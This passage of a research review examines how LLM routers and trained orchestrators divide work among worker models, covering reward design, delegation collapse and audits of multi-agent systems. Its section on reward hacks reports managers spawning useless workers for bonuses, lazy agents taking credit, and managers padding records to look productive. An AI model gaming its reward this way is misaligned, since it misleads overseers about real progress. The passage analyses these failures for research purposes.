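| Three | Nearest-neighbour router | 72.5% | 48.8% |
| Three | Fine-tuned embedding router | 78.5% | 57.4% |
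| Six | Always Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 13.3% |
| Six | Small neural network | 58.7% | 20.2% |
| Six | Naive Bayes router | 50.7% | 31.2% |
| Six | BaRP | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Six | Always Ministral-14B | 22.9% | 22.8% |

When a router can choose among three models, always calling Qwen3-235B is a mistake. Another router that learned from the same partial data solved 10.6 percentage points more of the tasks and was more likely to pick the fastest model that succeeded.

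With six models, whether a router is better than a single model depends on the objective. No router solved more tasks than Qwen3-235B alone, so a user who cares only about success has no tested reason to prefer one. The neural network router's success rate was 1.7 points lower than Qwen3-235B's, a difference that could be due to chance, but it chose the fastest successful model more often. Qwen3-235B has the longest median time of the six models, 16.4 seconds per task, despite its better planning.

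BaRP's results match those of Ministral-14B, the least accurate of the six models, on every reported measure. BaRP evidently collapsed to always choosing that model, although its training includes an entropy bonus. Ministral's median time is 0.6 seconds, about 16 seconds less than Qwen3-235B's, but its success rate is 37 points lower. If these medians are typical, always calling Ministral is better than always calling Qwen3-235B only for a user who considers each second of waiting at least as bad as losing about 2.4 points of success.

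### Telling the explanations apart

When one label is the most common in the training data, a classifier learns to give that model a high score on every query, so class imbalance produces a model-level preference. Which model the router prefers depends on how developers treat ties. Suppose a small and a large model both answer most queries correctly, and the large one also answers some that the small one fails. If each query is labeled with the cheapest correct model, most labels will be the small model. If the router learns to predict quality instead, it will favor the large model, which has the higher average. The same stored results can therefore make a router collapse toward either model.

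Label noise can contribute to the same process. If developers break ties at random, the model that succeeds most often also receives the most labels, so the noise favors the strongest model. A good tie-breaking rule would keep weak models from gaining credit by luck, but it could increase concentration if the same model has the best record in most clusters.

These explanations can be tested in different ways. Removing each model's average score shows whether a fixed preference drives the choices. If retraining with a balanced loss raises recall well above chance, the features contain information that the most common label had hidden. Changing only the tie-breaking rule isolates label noise.

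None of these tests shows whether the concentration is a fault. To find out, developers need to compare the router with a rule that always calls the router's most-used model, on new queries and with the weights on quality, price and speed that users actually want. If another router does better with the same information available before choosing, the concentration is unjustified. If none does, the concentration may be justified, or the tested routers may all have missed the same useful information. A large gap between the router and the oracle doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the oracle chooses with the results already available.

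## Training runs of language-model managers

Developers can train a router on stored results, but they have to train an orchestrator on fresh runs that it directs itself, because its choices change what its workers produce next. These runs are expensive, and few developers repeat a training run with a single part of the reward removed. Training runs are therefore closer to real use than the maze experiments, but they provide less evidence about what causes a failure.

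### The Kimi K2.5 swarm

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes a manager that creates workers during a run, gives each one a subtask, and runs them in parallel. The workers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the manager treats their answers as observations. The developers froze the workers to avoid the instability of joint training, and because the final result is a poor guide to what each worker should learn.

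Training used small workers at first to save computation, then switched to larger ones. The manager's early experience therefore came from weaker workers, which may have made working alone look better, compared with delegating, than it would be later.

The manager's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the manager for creating workers. It is meant to prevent serial collapse, which the report describes as a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. The second, r_finish, rewards completed subtasks and is meant to discourage spurious parallelism. As the padding example showed, rewarding the finish rate does little to stop the manager from giving workers trivial subtasks. The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the task.

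Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup over a serial run. Such a reward would be harder to exploit than an "instantiation reward", which is what the report itself calls the term. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fade to zero during training, but Zhang notes that the public report does not disclose the schedule.

#### Critical steps

The developers also limited how long a run could take, using a measure that counts parallel work only once. They divide a run into stages. In each stage the manager either uses a tool itself or starts a group of workers, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest worker:

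critical steps = Σ over stages of (manager's steps + steps of the slowest worker).

Suppose a task requires reading 12 documents, at five steps each, and then combining the findings in one step. Starting a group of workers takes the manager one step.

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Manager reads everything | 61 | 61 |
| Four workers read three documents each | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 | 62 |
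| One worker reads nine documents, three read one each | 1 + 45 + 1 = 47 | 62 |
| Four workers read three each, and 16 more do a trivial one-step job | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 | 78 |

With a limit of 40 critical steps, only the two plans with an even split can finish. The task reward itself therefore encourages delegation, even after the bonuses have faded.

However, the limit does not discourage padding, because the 16 trivial workers finish before the slowest reader and so add nothing to the critical steps. The report correctly says that such workers bring "little benefit" under this measure, but they aren't penalized either. Once the bonuses are gone, the manager is no longer rewarded for creating these workers, but the limit doesn't push it to stop. The developers also describe a reward for using fewer tokens, which could discourage padding if it covers the workers' text.

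The training tasks also favoured delegation. The developers wrote prompts that called for many independent searches, long documents or many downloads. A single agent could hardly complete these tasks within its budget of steps and tool calls. The prompts included no instruction to work in parallel.

#### What the results support

*Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose gradually during training. This is consistent with the manager having avoided serial collapse, but it does not show why. The bonus, the limit on critical steps, and the choice of tasks all favoured delegation, and the main text includes no run that removes either of the two added reward terms and no run that collapsed. Zhang likewise concludes that the public material gives too little detail on such comparisons for others to reproduce the method. For the later K2.6, Zhang reports an increase from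 100 to 300 workers and from 1,500 to 4,000 coordinated steps, but treats these figures as evidence of scale in deployment, not of how the manager learned.

The company's own benchmark figures show the swarm ahead of a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | – | 79.0% |
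| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | – | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research, the swarm scored 17.8 points higher than the plain single agent, but only 3.5 points higher than a single agent with context management, which discards accumulated history to make room for new text. Much of the swarm's advantage on this benchmark may therefore come from giving each worker its own short context. The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent.

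These comparisons measure the whole system. To measure what the manager gained from training, the developers would have to compare it with an untrained manager that directs the same workers.

### Puppeteer: pruning or collapse

The Kimi reward initially encourages the use of more workers. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a manager, Puppeteer, trained to use fewer. Puppeteer picks one worker at a time. Each worker combines a language model with a way of reasoning, such as critique or summarising, and possibly a tool. The stated aim is for Puppeteer to favour effective workers and suppress less efficient ones.

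The reward is the quality of the answer minus a penalty for each step, λ × F × log(1 + t/φ), where t is the number of the step, φ is the maximum number of steps, and F reflects the computation used. The penalty therefore grows with each step. With the paper's λ of 0.1, a maximum of four steps, and F taken as 1, the penalties total about 0.06 for the first two steps and about 0.13 for the next two. Continuing from two steps to four is then worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by at least about 13 percentage points.

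The training method, REINFORCE, multiplies the update for every choice in a run by the run's total reward, and the published formula does not subtract an average reward. A run that earns 0.9 therefore makes all its choices more probable, even if the alternatives would have earned 0.95. These errors cancel out over many runs, but in a small sample they can favour whichever workers the manager happened to try first.

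Dang and colleagues compared the scores from the start and end of training. One set of workers all used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and another used a mixture of small models.

| Benchmark | One model, start | One model, end | Mixed models, start | Mixed models, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | 24.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 45.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 63.0 |
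| SRDD (software development) | 69.8 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| CommonGen-Hard (writing) | 63.2 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Average | 50.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 63.2 |

With a single model, training raised the average score by 10.8 points. The manager had no stronger model to switch to, so it must have learned which reasoning methods and tools to use, and in what order. With mixed models, it could also have learned which model suits which task, but the average rose by only 0.5 points and two of the four scores fell.

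Dropping a worker is pruning if the remaining workers can earn at least as much reward on every kind of task, and collapse if some tasks still need it. Usage statistics can't distinguish the two, because the worker's share falls in both cases. The drop on SRDD could mean that the manager suppressed a model that software tasks needed, but it could also be due to chance or to a penalty on each step that made a slightly worse answer with a lower penalty the better choice. To find out, researchers could bring back each suppressed worker on each kind of task and check whether quality minus the step penalty improves. The scores support pruning when all the workers share one model, but are inconclusive for the mixed set.

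### MAS-Orchestra: the whole plan at once

Puppeteer chooses its next worker after it receives the last one's output. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trained a manager that writes the complete plan before any worker starts. The manager uses one function to create workers and another to connect them, and it receives only each worker's name and settings. A fixed program then carries out the plan.

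Training is group-relative, and each plan receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On some tasks the reward can also depend on the answers to subtasks. Ke and colleagues argue that making a single decision avoids the problem of dividing credit among many steps. They contrast this approach with step-by-step systems such as ToolOrchestra, which also uses reinforcement learning to train a manager of specialised workers.

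The whole plan still receives a single reward, so a correct answer also reinforces the choice of a worker that contributed nothing. The basic reward doesn't penalize using more workers, so adding an unneeded but harmless one leaves the manager's reward unchanged.

A manager that plans in advance also cannot correct a mistake during the run. If the searcher returns wages for all of Portugal instead of Lisbon, the manager cannot send a second request. Like a router, it chooses workers before seeing any results, so relying on one worker is more often justified.

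Ke and colleagues let the user choose between a low setting, in which the manager may create at most one worker, and a high setting, in which it may create any number. They added this choice because not every problem benefits from a team. In their preliminary tests, even difficult competition mathematics problems often benefited little. A manager that works alone on such problems has not necessarily undergone serial collapse.

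### Delegations that pay off only together

A useful delegation can look bad until the manager learns what to do with the result. Suppose that the research assistant succeeds 70% of the time. An extra search for Lisbon wages costs 0.02 and raises the success rate to 90%, but only if the manager then passes the result to the coder. If it does so 5% of the time, the average reward for making the search is

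0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.68 = 0.69.

This is less than the 0.70 the manager earns without the search, so training discourages the search, even though searching and passing on the result would together earn 0.88. Searching raises the average reward only when the manager passes on the result more than 10% of the time. But the manager can learn to pass it on only in runs that include the search, and training makes those runs rarer. This could push a manager towards serial collapse even if the reward has no flaw.

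Liu and Xiong built a training method, IAPO, that accounts for interactions between a manager's decisions. Standard methods score each decision as if the manager's other decisions stayed the same. IAPO adds a term for every pair of decisions in a run to estimate the effect of changing both. It then tests each proposed update on fresh runs and accepts it only if a cautious estimate of the improvement is above zero. Liu and Xiong prove that ignoring interactions can lose half of the possible gain from an update. IAPO achieved the best possible gain on all three small tasks built to test this, while the standard objective failed on two.

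They also trained managers of frozen workers on long-input versions of five benchmarks. Removing the pair term lowered accuracy by 7 to 17 points on the two programming benchmarks, which suggests that interactions matter in practice too.

IAPO cannot make a manager start using a delegation that has zero probability, because each update at most doubles an action's probability. A delegation that the manager chooses once in 1,000 decisions needs at least nine accepted updates to reach a probability of 50%.

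### Training managers and workers together

Dr. MAS, a method that Feng and colleagues published in 2026, provides the evidence that joint training with group-relative scores is unstable and that normalising the scores separately for each agent helps. Zhang reports that tuning the settings did not fix the instability.

Separate scores can matter when the manager calls a worker only in difficult cases. Suppose the research assistant tries a question eight times and succeeds six times, for an average reward of 0.75. The manager calls the checker in only three attempts, when the draft looks doubtful, and one of these succeeds. Compared with the team's average, the checker's outputs score +0.25, −0.75 and −0.75, so training would discourage most of what it wrote. Compared with the checker's own average of 0.33, they score +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero. Training can then favour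 what the checker did in the successful attempt.

#### A controlled comparison

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, used separate averages of this kind to train three types of team on mathematics and programming. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The agents in a team either all shared one policy or had a separate policy for each role. They trained each of the 36 combinations once.

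In the manager-worker team, a manager writes a plan, up to three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer. Every agent receives the same reward, based on whether that answer is correct. As a control, the researchers trained a single model alone and then put it in every role of the same team. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For the trained teams, this is the percentage at the best point in training.

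| Task and model size | Untrained team | Team trained together, separate policies | Team trained together, shared policy | Team of models trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6B | 13.0 | 36.0 | 31.6 | 37.7 |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics, 4B | 54.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Programming, 0.6B | 6.7 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Programming, 1.7B | 15.0 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
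| Programming, 4B | 27.8 | 33.6 | 31.3 | 40.0 |

Jointly trained teams always outperformed the untrained team, but a model never trained as a manager or synthesiser did about as well as they did, or better. In this design, most of the benefit apparently comes from solving problems better rather than learning to coordinate. Without that model as a control, the gain would look like evidence of better management.

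The researchers ran each combination only once, and they matched the number of training steps but not the amount of computation. The workers were interchangeable copies, so the study cannot show whether a manager would settle on one of several different workers.

Joint training did help a team in which a writer produces an answer and an evaluator decides whether to send it back. When the two had separate policies, the team beat its control by 3 to 9 points in mathematics. The evaluator learned to return unfinished answers, and the writer learned to complete them. The manager-worker team, by contrast, works through each problem only once, so its manager never has to respond to a worker's result. Orchestrators that decide at every step might gain more from joint training, but the study does not test this.

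#### Shared and separate policies

When the roles share a policy, the balance between them depends on how the training loss is averaged. The method averages the loss over the tokens in each output, then over outputs. A 40-token final answer therefore counts as much as a 4,000-token solution, and each of its tokens has 100 times the weight. In the mathematics runs that Zeng and colleagues measured, the role that sets the final answer accounted for more than an equal share of the update, and the roles that solve problems learned slowly. A manager that writes short instructions and shares a model with its workers could have the same effect.

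Separate policies avoid this, and in the manager-worker team they reached a higher peak in four of the six comparisons, with the other two close enough to count as ties. But some of them later got worse. For the largest model on mathematics, samples from two points in training show what changed:

| Training step | Average worker correct | At least one worker correct | Final answer correct | Workers' outputs cut off by the length limit |
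|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 73% | 68% | 20% |
| 180 | 34% | 47% | 61% | 62% |

At step 180, the final answer was correct on more problems than at least one worker had answered correctly. The synthesiser must therefore have given a correct answer that no worker gave on at least 14% of the problems. It may have solved these problems itself or completed solutions that the workers had left unfinished. Counting calls would not reveal this change, because the team still called its workers on every problem.

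Repeated updates to shared weights are a better-supported cause of the decline than the shared reward. The shared reward seems plausible because 43% of the cut-off outputs at step 180 earned a reward for the team's correct final answer. However, Zeng and colleagues also tested a related team, in which three agents answer independently and another combines their answers, and accuracy still fell after they rewarded each agent for its own answer. It fell even when they trained a single role without a team. The three parallel agents share one set of trainable weights, which the method updated three times per training step. Merging these updates into one delayed the decline.

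### Lazy agents

A lazy agent contributes little but receives the same reward as its teammates. In a team of one planner and one reasoner, for example, the planner can write anything and still earn the reward if the reasoner can solve most problems alone. Both agents take part in every run, so the largest share of overall use is 50% and the entropy of use is at its maximum, even though the reasoner does nearly all the work.

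Zhang lists this as a known problem with shared rewards and describes SHARP, a method that uses Shapley values to estimate each agent's contribution. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the result across every order in which the agents could join the team. For example, if the reasoner alone succeeds 68% of the time, the planner alone never does, and together they succeed 70% of the time, the reasoner's Shapley value is 69 percentage points and the planner's is 1.

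- The reasoner adds 68 points if it joins first and 70 if it joins second, for a value of 69.
- The planner adds nothing if it joins first and 2 points if it joins second, for a value of 1.

Under a shared reward, both agents would receive credit for all 70 points. The Shapley value shows that the planner adds almost nothing, but to calculate it, developers have to estimate how the team would do without each agent, which takes many extra runs when the team is large. The method also assumes a fixed team, so it does not directly apply to a manager that creates workers during a run.

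### Reported reward hacks and a dominant worker

Zhang's survey lists five ways that language-model teams exploit their rewards. According to Zhang, published work has reported all five and directly measured at least two.

| What the reward measures | How agents exploit it | Countermeasures in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | The manager creates workers with nothing useful to do | Kimi's finish rate and critical steps |
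| The team's result | One agent contributes little and receives full credit | Estimates of each agent's contribution |
| A judge's score for messages | Agents write longer messages | Rewarding debates for reaching a resolution |
| Successful tool calls | Agents make many redundant calls | Rewarding calls only if the task succeeds |
| A verifier model's approval | The verifier and the agents drift together, so approval loses its meaning | Mostly tests that detect the drift |

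The countermeasures for tool calls and messages both tie the reward more closely to the final goal. A verifier is harder to fix when it comes from the same model family as the agents it judges, because both may make the same mistakes. One method trains its critic against a program that checks formal proofs, so it doesn't rely on another model's judgment.

Zhang also lists failures specific to trained managers. A manager can copy workers' summaries into its own record, which makes a run appear to progress without adding information. It can also have a different number of workers in deployment than in training, and researchers have rarely studied how well its learned behavior transfers. The padding example gives one reason for concern, because a higher limit on workers increases the reward a manager can get by exploiting a per-worker bonus.

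The failure closest to collapse as defined here is "one-dominant-agent collapse", in which a manager under a shared reward sends nearly all its delegations to one worker that happens to be slightly better than average. Zhang found no general fix among the works in the survey. Debate-based systems partly avoid the problem by making diversity part of the reward.

The mechanism fits bandit theory, but there is little evidence for it in trained orchestrators. In describing it, Zhang cites no training run in which researchers measured how concentrated the delegation was or compared the favoured worker with the neglected ones on the same tasks, so the manager may have been right to favour that worker.

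## Audits of finished and deployed systems

Teams that train a manager seldom publish how it divides its calls among workers. Researchers can find out by auditing the finished system. They run it on a common set of tasks and record which workers the manager calls, what the calls cost, and whether the answers are right.

### Six automatic systems against a five-sample vote

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that organise their own teams of language-model agents. MAS-Orchestra has a manager trained by reinforcement learning, and MaAS trains a controller that picks from a set of answering methods. AFlow and ADAS search for a good workflow by trying candidate programs on validation questions. MAS-Zero redesigns its team for every question, and DyLAN ranks its agents and keeps the most useful.

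The researchers used four base models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), very hard mathematics (HLE-Maths), software repair (SWE-Bench Lite), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and a finance task of their own. They did not run every combination.

In the baseline, which has no manager, the base model answers each question five times, reasoning step by step, and the most common answer wins. This controls for the extra chances to be right that teams get by making more calls. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-analysed nine studies of this kind, including one by Choi and colleagues. In that study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents reached 71.5%. A majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%, so the debate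 looks harmful when it is compared with the vote instead of a single answer.

By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, the automatic systems in the audit scored on average 4.1 points below the five-sample vote and 0.7 points below a single answer. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that such systems "consistently underperform" the vote while costing up to ten times as much. Their own results contain exceptions, including these:

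| System | Task | Base model | Points above the vote | Cost relative to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.2 | 0.5× |
| DyLAN | GPQA-Diamond | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4.2 | 0.7× |
| DyLAN | HLE-Maths | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6.0 | 1.6× |
| MAS-Orchestra | HLE-Maths | GPT-5 | 3.7 | 1.3× |
| MAS-Zero | HLE-Maths | GPT-5 | 4.3 | 11× |
| DyLAN | Finance | GPT-OSS-120B | 6.6 | 5.0× |
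| DyLAN | Finance | GPT-5 | 4.3 | 2.5× |
| MAS-Orchestra | Finance | GPT-5 | 6.0 | 1.9× |

*PACE* credits a team with a gain only against a baseline that uses at least as many resources. If money is the only resource counted, only the first two rows meet this standard, each with a gain of seven questions out of 166. The researchers ran Gemini only once, and the score of the GPT-OSS-120B vote varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Those two results are too weak to establish an advantage for DyLAN, but "consistently" is also too strong.

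The comparison favours the vote in two ways. The results table reports the vote's best observed score across the entries for the different systems. The costs also include the search for a workflow, which AFlow and ADAS carry out once per benchmark. A company answering millions of questions could spread that expense across them, so the tenfold figure overstates the cost of running these two systems, though not MAS-Zero, which searches again for every question.

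Four of the audit's authors helped build MAS-Orchestra, and three of them worked on MAS-Zero, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the two systems' poor results.

### What the trained managers chose

MaAS can answer directly with one plain call or use more elaborate methods. With GPT-5 as the base model, its controller divided its activations as follows:

| Method | GPQA-Diamond | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
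| One plain call | 24.1% | 74.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Several reasoned answers | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Vote over candidate answers | 14.8% | 5.6% |
| Criticise and revise | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Stop early | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| Calls per question | 6.0 | 1.4 |

The entropy of these choices is 2.53 bits on GPQA-Diamond, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six options, and 1.42 bits on BrowseComp-Plus. Jwalapuram and colleagues treat both patterns as failures because the controller hardly distinguishes between methods on GPQA-Diamond and nearly always picks the cheapest one on BrowseComp-Plus.

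The concentration on BrowseComp-Plus may be largely justified. A single reasoned answer from GPT-5 scored 83.3% there, while the five-sample vote scored 83.9% at about five times the cost. Because the extra calls added only 0.6 points, a controller whose objective includes the cost of each call should avoid them. MaAS scored 81.5%, about two points below the single reasoned answer, a gap small enough to be chance.

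The proposed explanation is that GPT-5 is often too strong for accuracy to guide MaAS's training. MaAS learns from four sampled workflows at a time, and when all four answer correctly, only the penalty on cost distinguishes them. This would happen on about half of the questions if each workflow succeeded 84% of the time, independently of the others. The researchers argue that large differences in cost then pushed the controller towards plain calls on BrowseComp-Plus, while small differences on GPQA-Diamond left it near the almost even spread it started with.

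This explanation is plausible, but the audit measured only the trained controller's choices. It does not report how strong the accuracy signal was during training, or any run without the cost penalty. A short training run could also leave a controller near its starting point. The researchers trained MaAS for one round, and the GPQA-Diamond split left only 32 questions outside the test set. Training longer with the same penalty would help separate the two explanations.

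MAS-Orchestra had four workers to choose from. It almost never used the one that reasons step by step or the one that votes over several such answers. The other two were Reflexion, which criticises and revises its own answer, and Debate, in which several agents argue.

| Task | Debate | Reflexion | Step-by-step reasoning | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.9% | 15.1% | 0% | 0% |
| HLE-Maths | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0% | 0% |
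| SWE-Bench Lite | 43.7% | 56.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 61.3% | 38.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Finance | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |

Jwalapuram and colleagues describe this as a rigid preference that ignores difficulty, since the manager chose Debate more often on the science questions than on the harder mathematics. But the manager did respond to the task. Debate's share ranges from 29% to 85% across the five datasets, and the mutual information between dataset and worker is about 0.14 bits if the datasets count equally. This dependence is weak and comes entirely from shifts between two of the four workers.

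The audit's baseline does nearly the same job as the neglected voting worker, so it helps test whether the manager was right to neglect that worker. With GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, the baseline vote scored 83.9% for \$67, while MAS-Orchestra scored 77.9% for \$87. Always calling a voting worker like the baseline would have been cheaper and more accurate, so the manager's preference looks like real collapse on this task. On HLE-Maths and the finance task, MAS-Orchestra beat the vote but cost more.

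The audit does not show where the preference came from. MAS-Orchestra's basic training reward gave the manager no reason to save money, but that would not explain a loss of accuracy. The researchers also used the manager as released, so it may have learned to prefer Debate and Reflexion with other base models, for which those two were the better choice.

### Similar faults without a trained manager

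Four of the six systems have no manager that learns through parameter updates, yet they showed some of the same symptoms. In DyLAN, the agents immediately agreed unanimously on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. They scored 54.4% when all had the same general role and 53.4% when they had specialist roles such as physicist and chemist. The one-point difference is well within chance on this test, but the specialist roles brought no visible benefit.

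AFlow's search often converged on one kind of workflow. Of 14 final workflows, seven ran the same prompt three times and voted on the answers, which is a smaller version of the baseline. Four of those seven scored below the baseline. The validation accuracy of ADAS's workflows often peaked early and then fell. According to Jwalapuram and colleagues, ADAS's developers confirmed that they had originally evaluated every candidate on the test set and reported the best, which favors candidates that score well by chance.

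MAS-Zero collects nine candidate answers and has a verifier choose one. The first four come from standard methods, starting with a single reasoned answer, and the other five come from successive redesigns of the team. As verifier, GPT-4o picked the first candidate more than 45% of the time, while GPT-5 spread its choices more widely over the first four. The five redesigns together received less than 15% of the choices, compared with 56% under an even split.

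The audit calls this a position bias, but the single reasoned answer always came first, so the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of content. The verifier may have chosen that answer because it was better. It may also have chosen the first of several identical answers, which does no harm. Technical failures also increase the first candidate's share, because MAS-Zero returns the single reasoned answer whenever the verifier fails, for example when the candidates exceed its maximum input length. Shuffling the candidates and counting only questions on which they disagree would show how much of the preference depends on position.

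In MAS-Zero, the verifier is the base model following a prompt, so a trained reward did not produce this pattern, and changing a manager's training signal would not fix it.

### A task with a known division of labour

Testing whether a manager fails to exploit teamwork requires a task where teamwork is useful, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a finance task with clear parts. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. The goal is to find which investor could have reached a certain profit first, or last. The work for each investor is separate until the final comparison.

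They also designed a team for it by hand. One agent turns the problem into a structured list, another finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the financial calculations. Ordinary Python code runs these steps for all investors in parallel and picks the winner.

| Base model | Five-sample vote | Expert-designed team | Cost relative to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% | 1.4× |
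| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% | 0.4× |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | 1.2× |

MAS-Orchestra, the best automatic system with GPT-5, reached about 63%. A far better way to organise the work existed, but none of the automatic systems came close to it.

The table does not measure the value of having several agents, because the designers knew the structure of every problem in advance and their program handled the coordination and the final comparison, where a language model can make mistakes. It lacks a control in which a single agent gets the same list of steps and the same code. Shorter contexts probably explain little of the gain, since the audit estimates that an average problem is about 4,300 tokens, which GPT-5 can easily read at once.

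### Systems that report gains

Later work partly answers the audit. In *MAS-Loop*, Lin, Yang and Qin (2026) train a manager together with a refiner, a second model that reads the log of a run, edits the team, and runs it again. They report the best overall results among the single-agent and automatic systems they compared. Lin and Qin also took part in the audit. *MAS-Gate* (2026) reports an average of 44.7 on seven benchmarks, against 33.3 for the strongest competing multi-agent system.

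These results count against the idea that automatic managers must lose to simple sampling. They also support the audit's conclusion about earlier systems. On one benchmark outside its training tasks, *MAS-Gate* found that all six of its multi-agent rivals scored below a single reasoned answer. In both cases, however, the people who ran the comparison also built the winning system. The complete version of MAS-Loop also runs a team twice for each task, so the computation it uses matters as much as its score.

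The audit suggests that only strong base models benefit from complex teams, but *OptiMAS* (2026), which evolves a team through repeated revision, reports larger gains with GPT-5 than with the more capable Gemini 3. *MASTraceBench* (2026) also qualifies the audit's broader claims, since a debate scored 80 on one of its tasks and a vote scored 50. It also found that a team's final answer can be worse than the best proposal from one of its agents, so a team may fail to select a right answer it already has.

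### Parallel workers and saved time

Managers that create workers during a run need a different kind of audit. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten language models the role of manager on 400 problems of eight types, from downloading files to finding the cause of a software failure. The managers shared a pool of six worker models and could not use tools or answer a problem themselves, which rules out serial collapse.

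The benchmark separates the amount of parallel work from the time it saves:

parallelism rate = average number of workers running, while at least one is running

parallelism gain = (total time of all model and tool calls) / (actual duration of the run).

A manager that plans for ten minutes and then runs four workers for five minutes has a rate of 4 and a gain of (10 + 20)/15, or 2. If it plans for one minute instead, the rate is still 4, but the gain rises to (1 + 20)/6, or 3.5.

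Kimi K2.5, whose developers had rewarded it early in training for creating workers, had the highest rate. Its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Running more workers at once therefore did not reliably save more time. It also did not ensure good answers, since Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 across the eight tasks, while GPT-5.4, the best manager, averaged 50.5. This evidence is not enough to blame Kimi's training reward, because the ten models differ in many other ways.

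One weakness of the gain is that it counts duplicated work as time saved. If the manager in the example adds four workers that repeat the same five-minute job, the gain rises from 3.5 to 41/6, or about 6.8, although the run finishes no sooner. Using the gain as a training reward would therefore encourage spurious parallelism. Measuring the time actually saved requires comparing the run's duration with that of a sensible serial run.

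Gao and colleagues compared accuracy at equal cost by letting a single agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, keep revising until it had spent as much as a team managed by the same model. The team still did better on three of four tasks. On long-text generation, the single agent scored 26.2 without the extra budget and 31.3 with it, while the team scored 40.5. The team could also call five other models, so some of its lead may come from their abilities rather than the division of work.

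Better instructions reduced some of the managers' mistakes. Gao and colleagues summarised earlier runs into notes on workflows, practical tricks, and the strengths of each worker, then put the notes in the manager's prompt. GPT-5.4's score on diagnosing software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4. Removing the notes on the workers reduced performance more than removing either of the other kinds. The model's parameters never changed, so at least part of the original weakness came from missing information. However, the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, and notes from one type of task often hurt performance on another.

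### Commercial routers

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White et al., 2026) audited six off-the-shelf routers for companies in 14 settings. Most of these routers are closed, unlike the academic ones in RouterWorld, so the researchers could see only which model each router selected. They then ran the selected models themselves on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks.

Their baseline ignores the question and picks at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the 26 they tested. They set the proportions so that the baseline costs the same as the router under test. No commercial router beat this baseline. The table shows six of the settings.

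| Router | Points relative to random choice | Link with difficulty | Link with source | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (medium) | −5.5 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Azure (balanced) | −8.4 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 13 |
| Not Diamond (cost) | −8.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 5 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | −1.0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Nadir (two tiers) | −1.4 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Orca (adaptive) | −10.5 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 96 |

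The link with difficulty would be 1 if harder questions always went to more capable models. The link with source, an adjusted form of mutual information, would be 1 if a question's benchmark fully determined which model it went to.

The random baseline has an advantage that a vendor lacks, because Wang and colleagues chose its two models after testing all 26. Some routers also could not call Gemini 3.7 Flash. When they restricted the random choice to models available to each router, five of the 14 settings performed within noise of it, and the other nine still did worse.

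#### Four faults

The researchers name four faults. Routers hardly respond to difficulty, and no setting scored above 0.20 on the link between difficulty and routing. Five settings tended to send questions with long answers to cheaper models, although such questions are usually harder. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model. Most could also call many models that were worse value than the alternatives.

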